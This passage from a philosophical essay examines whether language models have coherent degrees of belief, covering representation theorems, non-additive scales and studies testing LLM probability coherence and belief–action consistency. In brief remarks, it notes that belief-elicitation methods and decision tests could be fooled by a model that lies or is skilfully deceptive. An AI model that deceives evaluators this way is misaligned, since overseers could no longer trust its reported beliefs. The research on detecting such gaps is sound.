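*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on Elliott's website, adds a scale on which degrees of belief combine by multiplication. If we replace each probability p with 10 to the power of p, an attack gets about 2, no attack gets about 5, and the certain event gets their product, 10. To value an act, the system raises the numbers for attack and no attack to the power of the act's utility in each case, then multiplies the results. The bet comes to about 40 and the sure thing to 100.

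Savage's theorem gives a unique probability, but only among representations that use the expected utility rule. Zynda argues that preferences alone don't show that the agent uses that rule.

### Non-additive numbers and non-additive rankings

We can turn b back into a probability by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. Its non-additivity comes entirely from our choice of numbers.

The capacity for Ellsberg's urn, by contrast, cannot be turned into a probability by any rescaling that preserves its order. It ranks red above black, but "red or yellow" below "black or yellow". Every such rescaling keeps both comparisons, and no probability satisfies both. With finitely many events, a capacity has an order-preserving rescaling to a probability exactly when some probability gives the same likelihood ranking. The linear program that checks likelihood rankings can therefore determine whether a capacity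 can be rescaled in this way.

Even a likelihood ranking that passes doesn't guarantee expected utility. Suppose a spinner has four equally likely quarters, and an agent uses the square of each event's probability as its capacity. It values these acts by the Choquet integral:

| Act | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarters 3 and 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
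| F* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.625 |
| G* | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 |

When this agent bets a fixed prize on events, it always picks the more probable one, so its likelihood ranking fits an ordinary probability. But it prefers G to F and F* to G*, even though F* and G* differ from F and G only in that both pay 10 in the last two quarters. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, so no combination of probability and utility can reproduce them under the expected utility rule. An observer who tested only the likelihood ranking would miss the violation.

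### When do two scales describe the same beliefs?

Alan Hájek replies to Zynda that b violates Kolmogorov's axioms, which define probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief are probabilities. He calls this reply "flat-footed". *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that the axioms apply to functions, whereas beliefs are states of an agent. On this view, probabilism can at most require that some probability function represent those states accurately, and b might represent them too.

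The draft compares belief with length. If we lay two rods end to end, their lengths in metres add up. If we instead record each length as 10 raised to its number of metres, the recorded numbers multiply. Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far it stretches, then needs a different formula, but the spring behaves as before. Similarly, Zynda's scale needs a different formula for combining belief with utility.

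We have good reason to prefer p because multiplying and adding is easier than the alternatives, which is also why people measure rods in metres. But this convenience isn't evidence that an agent with additive numbers differs in any way from an agent with Zynda's.

If every representation that yields the same preferences described the same beliefs, belief would be nothing more than preference. The draft avoids this by requiring separate translations for belief and utility. Each old number must always translate to the same new number, and it must be possible to combine any belief function with any utility function. Zynda's scale and the multiplying scale meet both requirements.

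Changing an event's probability and adjusting utilities to compensate does not give a fixed translation between old and new utilities. Suppose we raise the probability of an attack from 0.3 to 0.6 and lower that of no attack from 0.7 to 0.4. To keep the preferences the same, a utility of 10 has to become 5 if there is an attack and 17.5 if there isn't. Rotated probabilities in Bolker's theory have no fixed translation either, because a proposition's new probability depends on its desirability as well as its old probability.

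Zynda is more sceptical and thinks that, at most, the properties shared by all the rival belief functions are real. That seems to leave only the order of likelihood. The draft's objection is that a property can be real even if different scales express it differently. For example, "A is twice as likely as B" means p(A) = 2p(B) on the usual scale and b(A) − 1 = 2(b(B) − 1) on Zynda's.

The order alone also leaves out how strongly an agent believes something, which affects choice. Two agents may both think A more likely than not, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.9. If they have the same utilities, a bet with utility 10 if A is true and −20 if it isn't is worth −2 to the first and 7 to the second. So the objection to a purely ordinal view of belief seems right, at least for anyone who thinks beliefs help cause choices.

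### Fitting the numbers and having the beliefs

Preference functionalism is the view that to have certain degrees of belief and utilities is just to have preferences that those numbers represent. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) reject using representation theorems to define belief this way. Their simplest example is a bank machine, which isn't a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though we can represent it as one.

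They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximizer, suffers a blow to the head. He acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

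A functionalist could reply that such a mind is impossible, because beliefs that don't influence preferences aren't beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumption doesn't follow from the theorem. Following David Christensen, they add that beliefs affect much more than preferences. Beliefs also cause emotions such as anger and fear, which can interfere with how beliefs affect action. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. An observer who inferred their beliefs from that choice would wrongly conclude that they think the cockroach could hurt them.

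These other effects make the Holmes case more plausible. If Holmes expects Moriarty's plans to succeed, is surprised when they fail, and says so when asked, we have reason to think he has Moriarty's beliefs, whatever he prefers. Elliott also defends degrees of belief about one's own acts, which are a further problem for functionalists who rely on Savage.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further and treat degree of belief as a primitive concept that we shouldn't try to define in terms of bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about what is likely but no preferences. Bolker's theory can't recover this monk's beliefs, because a ranking on which everything ties fits every probability. But taking belief as primitive gives an observer no way to find out what the monk believes. It also works better for people than for machines, because nobody seriously doubts that people have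 beliefs, while whether machines have them is part of the question.

Bradley explains that Ramsey thought of degrees of belief as causes of action and used preferences to measure them, not to define them. Ramsey didn't trust introspection, because our strongest beliefs often come with hardly any feeling. He admitted that the expected utility rule didn't fit all the facts, but considered it a useful approximation.

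On this view, preferences are evidence about belief for anyone who has independent reason to accept the rule. This seems the most reasonable use of a representation theorem, because it allows the observer to be wrong about Holmes and makes other evidence relevant, such as what the agent says.

### Do language models have degrees of belief?

A language model produces probabilities for the next token in a text. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that these aren't degrees of belief in propositions. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 needn't reflect any doubt about the capital, because the text could also continue with "located" or "a".

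They also ask whether models have beliefs at all. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, not every such state is a belief, because a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant would be mistaken to believe they were, but not to imagine it.

Developers first train a model to predict text, and by that standard its internal states are correct if they help it predict. A false but simple picture of the world could help more with prediction than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training don't generally have beliefs. The standard can change if further training rewards truthful answers, if a camera connects the model to its surroundings, or if people select the training text for its truth. They concede that human raters reward answers the raters believe are true, which may not be close enough to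 rewarding the truth.

For models that do have beliefs, they propose a way to get from tokens to propositions. They ask the model "Is it the case that A?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree ("yes", "sure", "yeah") and of all those that disagree. The model's degree of belief in A is then

agree / (agree + disagree)

If agreement has a total probability of 0.6, disagreement has 0.15, and evasive answers have the remaining 0.25, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Counting only "yes" and "no" approximates this. If "yes" has probability 0.5 and "no" has 0.1, the estimate is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

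Their definition doesn't guarantee additivity. A model that gives A a value of 0.8 might give "A is false" a value of 0.4 when asked about it separately, for a total of 1.2. They regard this as a fault in the model's beliefs, not in the definition, and use an argument by Joyce to support requiring additivity. The argument defines a number's inaccuracy as its squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. The pair 0.8 and 0.4 has a total inaccuracy of 0.20 if A is true and 1.00 if A is false. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 is more accurate in both cases, with totals of 0.18 and 0.98. Joyce proved that for any non-additive set of numbers like this, some probability assignment is more accurate whether A is true or false.

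The argument assumes a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't count against Zynda's b. If we give truths the value 10 and falsehoods the value 1, the same reasoning supports b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1 for incompatible A and B.

Zynda's distinction therefore matters for anyone who tests a model. Suppose a model gives A a value of 0.8 and "A is false" a value of 0.4. These don't add up to 1, but the cause could be a general bias towards yes answers, which a rescaling might remove. If the model also gives B a value of 0.7 and "B is false" a value of 0.3, it ranks A above B and "A is false" above "B is false". No rescaling that preserves this order can turn the four values into probabilities, because if A is more probable than B, "A is false" must be less probable than "B is false". This ranking is better evidence of non-additive belief than a sum of 1.2, provided the differences are too large to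 be noise.

Contradictory answers still might not show that the model is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues note that text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model may give contradictory answers because it has learned that text well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model on text whose contradictions they control. In a companion study with partly synthetic text, the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in its training data.

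Hofweber and colleagues also limit their definition to revealed belief, meaning the beliefs that a model's answers express. If a model had learned to lie, the definition would give the wrong result, even if its answers were coherent.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a broader test in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which covers a model's internal states as well as its answers. To count as a representation of belief, an internal state should be accurate where we can expect the model to be right, coherent across related propositions, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Researchers can ask "Is it the case that A?" in the same way for every proposition and check the results for accuracy and coherence. The standard of use is harder to meet, because the resulting number describes how the model would answer one question,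 and the model might rely on something else when it chooses what to do.

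## Do language models' stated probabilities add up?

Testing whether a model's beliefs are coherent requires its probabilities for several related propositions. Researchers get these in different ways, and the same model can fail the test in opposite directions depending on the method.

### How researchers get a number from a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) ask for the model's confidence that a statement is true, from 0% to 100%, and average five answers. In some variants, the model reasons step by step first, or writes arguments for and against the statement.

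The probabilities that language models write as numbers tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B was asked for 960 probabilities and used only eight different values, and 70% of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05. Verbal answers such as "likely" have to be converted into numbers, which adds its own error. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), 19 models did this conversion on a scale from 0 to 100. Their values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 on average, compared with 85 for people.

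Researchers can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. For a yes/no question, they can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Hofweber and colleagues do. For a numerical answer, Freedman and Toni take the five most likely numbers and average them, weighted by probability. In one of their examples, "95" has probability 0.803 and "90" has 0.179, and the average is 94. Typed-decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

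A third method uses the model's internal activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations for statements they know to be true or false, and then apply it to new statements.

### What the numbers should satisfy

Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. If a model's numbers come from an additive probability, they pass these checks:

- Negation: X and "not X" add up to 1.
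- Partition: X, Y and Z add up to 1.
- Disjunction: "X or Y" gets the sum of X and Y.
- Monotonicity: "X or Y" gets at least as much as X.

Researchers can run these checks without knowing which proposition is true, but passing them isn't a sign of knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a system that always gives 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to any pair passes every check, even though its probabilities don't indicate which label is correct.

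### GPT-4 and the human pattern

An early study of this kind is by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including these two:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

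P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

People's answers to the first sum, which has as many positive terms as negative ones, average about zero. Their answers to the second, which has one extra positive term, average more than zero, and with two extra positive terms the excess is about twice as large. All four models showed a similar pattern, though the larger ones deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, as people's do.

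### Claims and their negations

Freedman and Toni's April 2025 study uses 517 uncertain claims, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim comes with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. They tested seven models, GPT-4o on 100 of the claims and the others on 400.

When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a claim and its negation probabilities that summed to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 59% of cases. Llama 3 did so in 94% of cases. GPT-4o gave a narrower version of a claim a lower probability than the original in 66% of cases, and a broader version a higher probability than the original in 74%.

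The remaining cases aren't all reversals, because Freedman and Toni count ties as failures, and a model that writes round numbers will often produce ties. When they used weighted averages of the most likely numbers, which should rarely tie, GPT-4o's scores rose to 76% and 83%. The study is therefore better evidence of negation failures than of monotonicity failures.

Newer models do much better on negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this check almost perfectly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that they passed simple checks of this kind in almost all cases.

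### Three labels that add up to 1.14

Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026 on 160 items with three possible labels each. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a premise, contradict it, or do neither. For each label they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. These are the average results, with Qwen's probabilities taken from its next-token distribution:

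| Check | Required | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| X + "not X" | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| X + "Y or Z" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "Y or Z" − (Y + Z) | 0 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Label rated more than 0.05 above an event that includes it | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |

Jev's stated probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities for X and "not X" were further from adding up to 1 when it was unsure. On average, their sum differed from 1 by 0.14 when its probability for X was close to 0.5, and by 0.02 when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

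Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. But when Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the pairs added up to 1.05 on average, and both numbers were above one half in 47 pairs. At least part of the failure therefore comes from how researchers extract the numbers. Similarly, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in psychologists' terms in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that poor performance on one form of a question need not mean that the model lacks the underlying competence.

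### When "A or B" gets less than A

*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When asked where a guitar is relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When Noh and colleagues merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option 0.31.

They tested 3,427 merged options. The smallest model gave a merged option, on average, a probability 11.5 percentage points below the sum of its parts' probabilities, and 31% of merged options got at least 5 points less than their most likely part. The average shortfall was still 5.4 points in the largest model.

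Ordinary training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy from about 61% to 67% but made its probabilities less coherent. The average distance between its answers to regrouped questions and the sums of its original answers grew from 14.8 to 19.3 points. Noh and colleagues then trained the model on each question in several groupings and set the target for a merged option to the sum of the targets for its parts. This method, CORE, reduced the distance to 5.8 points and raised accuracy to 67%.

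CORE also made decisions more consistent. With a cutoff of 0.5, the base model's answer to a merged option led to a different decision from its original answers in 18.6% of cases, compared with 7.4% after training. The improvement mostly carried over to new wordings such as "one of", but less so to "X / Y", where the distance was still 11.7 points. The training taught the model to report numbers that nearly add up, but this doesn't show that the model had additive beliefs all along.

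### Probabilities with a "neither" category

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad used probes on 12 models in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. For each statement, the probe assigns probabilities to "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1. The training examples for "neither" were statements about invented things, such as the location of a city that doesn't exist.

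Dies and colleagues compared the probe's numbers for a statement P, another statement Q, and the conditional "Given Q, P". In the logic they use, the conditional is neither true nor false if Q is false, so its probability of being true can't exceed P's. At most 0.21% of pairs met this and three similar requirements exactly, but small adjustments to the numbers would usually have made them comply. The median adjustment per number was 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for word definitions. This near-coherence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels used to train the conditional probe followed the same logic.

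The "neither" category can also make a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation appear not to add up to 1. Suppose a statement gets 0.6 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.3 for "neither". If we treat the first two numbers as the model's belief in the statement and in its negation, they add up to only 0.7. If "neither" means that the model is undecided, a belief function can represent this by leaving a mass of 0.3 uncommitted. But if it means that the statement has no truth value, the three numbers are ordinary additive probabilities of three possibilities.

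### What could represent each failure

Suppose A and B are incompatible, and a model gives A 0.5 and B 0.3. What could represent its answers depends on the number it gives to "A or B". The table is a derivation from the definitions, not a finding of any of these studies:

| "A or B" | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| 0.9, more than the sum | A belief function |
| 0.8, the sum | An additive probability |
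| 0.7, less than the sum but more than A | An upper probability, or support theory |
| 0.4, between A and B | An averaging quotient |
| 0.2, less than both | None of these |

An upper probability is the highest probability that any member of a credal set gives to an event. The highest values for A and B may come from different members, so the highest value for "A or B" can be less than their sum but never more. With a belief function, the value for "A or B" can be more than the sum but never less, because it also includes any mass assigned to the pair as a whole. Capacities in general can give "A or B" a value of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, but not 0.4 or 0.2, because enlarging an event never lowers its capacity.

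Jev's averages rule out a belief function, which would have to give "Y or Z" at least 0.76, the sum of the 0.38 each for Y and Z. The average for "Y or Z" is only 0.62. Whether an upper probability fits depends on the wording. If the highest probability of "Y or Z" is 0.62, the lowest probability of X is about 0.38. The lowest probabilities of Y and Z, worked out the same way, are also about 0.38, so every member of the credal set would have to give the three labels a total of at least about 1.13, which is impossible. An upper probability can fit the wording "not X", which gets 0.67, because the lowest probability of each label is then about 0.33 and the three total no more than 1.

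Here "not X" and "Y or Z" are the same event, so any function of events must give them the same number. Support theory can give them different numbers because it assigns numbers to descriptions. It also correctly predicts that the numbers for Jev's three labels add up to more than 1. But it predicts that spelling out "not X" as "Y or Z" doesn't lower the number, and Li and colleagues found that it did in both models.

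In Noh and colleagues' study, the strength of a merged option looks more like an average of its parts' strengths than their sum. They measured each option's strength by dividing its probability by the total probability of the options that weren't merged, then tried to predict a merged option's strength from those of its parts. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so that A has strength 2 and B has strength 1/3. Adding the strengths gives "A or B" a probability of 0.7, as coherence requires. Averaging them gives 0.54, and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product) gives 0.45.

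Noh and colleagues compared four predictions at four model sizes, and the sum was the worst at every size. The geometric mean was the best at the three smaller sizes, and the ordinary average was the best at the largest. These models give each option a score and turn the scores into probabilities so that the geometric mean of two strengths corresponds to the average of two scores. So the score for "A or B" seems to be closer to the average of the scores for A and B than to the score that coherence requires.

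An average of scores is a quotient of two measures, the total score of the parts and the number of parts. The fit is rough, however, since the geometric mean is typically off by a factor of about 1.7 in the smallest model, compared with 3.1 for the sum. Some of the 31% of merged options that fall well below their likeliest part may also fall below both parts, which no averaging quotient allows.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the model lacks additive probabilities. When asked for the probability of an option given the image, a model might instead give the probability of the image given the option. That probability averages, like the chance of meeting the release system's single goal. If it is 0.9 given A and 0.1 given B, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, it is 0.5 given "A or B". None of the evidence shows that the models do this, but if they did, their answers would average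 even if their underlying probabilities were additive.

### Could noise around coherent beliefs explain the failures?

Zhu and Griffiths think that coherent probabilities may lie behind the incoherent answers. They favour a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. It supposes that a person with an underlying probability θ for an event draws N samples from memory or imagination and combines them with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. If the prior counts as much as β extra samples for the event and β against it, the average answer is

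(N / (N + 2β)) · θ + β / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A", and 0.5 for "A or B", the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5. The answers for the two parts then sum to 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the answer for "A or B". Each extra positive term in a sum adds another 0.1, which is the pattern that people and the four models showed.

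In a rival theory, there is no prior and people sometimes misread their samples. If they misread one sample in ten, the average answer is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which is again 0.8θ + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results don't distinguish the theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because other research links next-word prediction to Bayesian inference.

Jev's results also test whether the prior pulls answers towards 0.5. If it does, a statement and its negation still add up to 1 on average, but three labels add up to more than 1. A total of 1.14 requires the formula 0.72θ + 0.14, which predicts an average of 0.62 for "Y or Z", the figure Li and colleagues found. But the formula also predicts 0.62 for "not X", and Jev's average was 0.67. It also limits average answers to between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev's answers are often more extreme. And a pull towards 0.5 can't explain why the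 labels add up to only 0.71 under Qwen's token probabilities.

Random variation between repeated answers explains even less. Jev's answers to the same question differed by only 0.012 on average. Li and colleagues calculate that a coherent system with this much noise would miss the negation total by 0.013, but Jev missed it by 0.064. They did not control for paraphrase, so some of the remaining error may come from sensitivity to wording.

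Potash measured that sensitivity by asking some questions in three wordings. His test uses the law of total probability. For example, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely its report is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. If these estimates are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the report should have a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash compares this with the model's direct estimate of that probability, using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

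The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. For the other five models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.37. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's largely persisted across wordings. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had a persistent gap that Potash could distinguish from zero.

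A persistent gap rules out noise that averages out across wordings, but not the Bayesian Sampler, because its prior shifts the answers in the same way in every wording. Suppose a source has a 0.9 probability of being careful, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.1 if it isn't. The report then has a 0.82 probability of being true. If the prior changes every probability θ to 0.8θ + 0.1, the direct answer becomes 0.756, but the other three answers imply 0.705. The gap is 0.26 in log-odds, about as large as Gemini's persistent gap.

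The direction of the gaps is harder for the Bayesian Sampler to explain. On one set of items that presented evidence in words, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers were too high compared with its other answers, while Gemini's were too low. If the two models had similar underlying beliefs, a pull towards 0.5 should have moved both in the same direction.

The results for merged options are even harder to explain. A prior that treats every listed option alike would give a merged option less than the sum of its parts, but never less than its most likely part. Suppose a question has four options, and A and B have underlying probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With eight samples and a prior worth one sample per option, A gets 5/12 (0.42) and B gets 1.8/12 (0.15). Merging them leaves three options, so "A or B" gets 5.8/11 (0.53), which is less than the sum of the parts (0.57) but more than A alone. Sensitivity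 to the order of the options doesn't account for the failures either. Noh and colleagues estimate that it would produce an average distance of only 3.3 points in the smallest model, compared with the actual 14.8.

### Wrong sums and sound rankings

When the pull of a prior is the only distortion, the average answers still rank events correctly, because 0.8θ + 0.1 rises with θ. If X, Y and Z have underlying probabilities of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, their average answers are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. The average answers for "X or Y", "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are 0.7, 0.66 and 0.54. All six answers are in the same order as the underlying probabilities, so the likelihood ranking fits an additive probability even though the answers themselves aren't additive. As with Zynda's scale, rescaling the numbers removes the non-additivity.

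A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation can also sum to far less than 1 and still rank the two sensibly. For the label "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". These sum to only 0.53, but they rank the two statements in the same order as probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 would.

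A failure of monotonicity is more serious, because no probability function can rank an event below one of its parts. Li and colleagues' questions allow twelve monotonicity checks per item. Jev failed by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, or about one per item on average, though the failures may be concentrated in a few items. To find out how many items have a ranking that fits some probability function, researchers would have to run the linear program for likelihood rankings on each item separately, using only differences too large to be noise.

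## Do language models' choices fit a probability and a utility?

A model could state probabilities that add up correctly and still not use them when it chooses. Comparing its stated probabilities with its choices is harder than checking that the probabilities add up, because its choices also depend on its utilities.

Suppose a model decides whether to test a patient for kidney disease. If missing a case is r times as bad as an unnecessary test, testing has the lower expected harm when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + r). A model that orders the test may assign disease a probability of 0.6 and treat both errors as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Or it may assign a probability of only 0.25 and treat a missed case as four times as bad, which puts the threshold at 0.2. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise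 any behaviour.

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling the model which utilities to use, or by finding something that follows from acting on a belief, whatever the utilities are.

### Why more choices don't solve the problem

Collecting more choices of the same kind helps little. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) models an agent that tends to pick the option with the highest expected utility but sometimes picks another. Its chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(α × the option's expected utility). If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when α is 10, and over 99% when α is 50.

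Helzner fitted this model to simulated choices and estimated α well, but could learn little about beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. With a realistic number of choices, including lotteries with stated chances narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%, although such lotteries determine the utilities in principle.

Helzner also applied the method to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and urns like Ellsberg's. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and detected a systematic effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method can't test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the agent has an additive probability and treats any departure from expected utility as noise.

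### A test that works for any utility

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require knowing the model's utility function. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then present the same evidence in a fresh conversation and ask for a diagnosis. If the model acts on the probability it stated, then among patients with the same stated probability, its diagnosis should not help predict who is ill.

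Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the model acts only on the 0.3, its diagnoses don't depend on which of these patients are ill, so about 12 of the 40 should be ill, the same 30% as among the other 60. If 24 of the 40 are ill and only 6 of the 60, the model used information that its stated probability doesn't reflect. This test doesn't require the stated probability to be accurate. If half of each group were ill, the model would be badly calibrated but would still pass.

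The argument holds for any utility that depends only on the diagnosis and the truth, and it allows for random errors. It also covers agents that distort probabilities or prefer to stay close to a default policy, as long as the evidence affects their choices only through their beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues have to exclude utilities that depend on the evidence itself. Otherwise one could explain any behaviour, without attributing beliefs to the model, by a utility that favours whichever diagnosis it makes for each patient. But with this restriction, a model can fail the test even though it reported its belief honestly. This happens if the model diagnoses older patients more readily because its utility gives more weight to missed disease in them, and older patients are also ill more often than others with the same stated probability.

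A second condition is needed because a model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would meet the first. As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present. The models in the study could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and nobody knows in advance where deferring ranks among the three. A linear program therefore searches for scores for the actions that make the average score rise from each group of patients to the next. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both conditions, its choices match those of some nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs, though a skilfully deceptive model could also meet both.

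They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the diagnosis carried extra information about the truth. To measure how much, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the diagnosis together. Including the diagnosis reduced the squared error of the predictions by these amounts:

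| Model | Average reduction | Range over the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1% to 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −3% to 22% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0% to 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5% to 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, four of them for heart disease. So the evidence that stated probabilities omit something is stronger than the evidence that the omission matters much. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were borderline, and one (Llama 4 Scout on fever) failed.

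Neither condition tests additivity. When there are only two possibilities, such as ill and not ill, both conditions depend only on which patients get the same number and how the numbers are ordered. So a model that reported 9p + 1 instead of p, as on Zynda's scale, would get the same results on both. Yamin and colleagues accept that an agent could act faithfully on beliefs that violate the axioms of probability. They checked the axioms separately with the law of total probability, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on that check.

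Non-additive beliefs could also cause a violation. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness both for patients with full records and for patients with sparse ones, but its beliefs allow a wide range of probabilities for the sparse records, and it defers on them. If illness is more common among patients with sparse records, deferral predicts illness and the model violates the condition. A credal set would explain this, because a single number can't express the width of the range. But a model that has a single probability and reports it inaccurately could produce the same violation.

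### Telling the model what to want

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, supply the utility instead. They asked seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. The models had to maximise either expected money or the expected logarithm of money. Suppose a model has $100 and gives an event a probability of 0.6 when the market gives it 0.4. It should bet all $100 on the event to maximise expected money, but a third of the $100 to maximise the expected logarithm.

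The models bet on the side favoured by their stated probabilities at most 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the other side more than half the time. When maximising the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than not betting at all. Random error doesn't explain this well, because each model's choice of side was similar under the two utilities. Most models could also bet correctly on simple problems such as a fair coin.

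But the models stated their probabilities before they saw the market's. A market probability is evidence, and a model that starts at 0.6 and sees a market probability of 0.4 might reasonably lower its own to 0.35 and bet against the event. The prompt told the models to follow their own beliefs, but it also called the market fair, which could suggest that the market's probabilities were about right. Asking the models for their probabilities again after showing them the market's would test this explanation.

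Another result from Pal and colleagues makes such swings more plausible. They asked the models for a patient's probability of diabetes before and after revealing more measurements. Llama 3.1 8B's second answer differed by roughly 24 percentage points from what Bayes' rule required given its other answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's differed by roughly 50. The extra measurements made the predictions worse for every model except GPT-4o.

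Credal sets don't explain the betting results, because an agent that follows the worst-case rule may bet too little but doesn't bet on the wrong side.

Pal and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't assume a utility, in which they told the models that their answers were wrong. However averse a model is to contradicting users, it should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale where 1 means that a model always does this and −1 means that it always does the opposite, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable model, averaged 0.44, so it was less consistent in this respect.

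*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their decisions to answer or abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The study found that models kept answering under high penalties even though their stated confidence was informative, and that a simple rule based on that confidence would have avoided large losses.

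### One number behind sixteen answers

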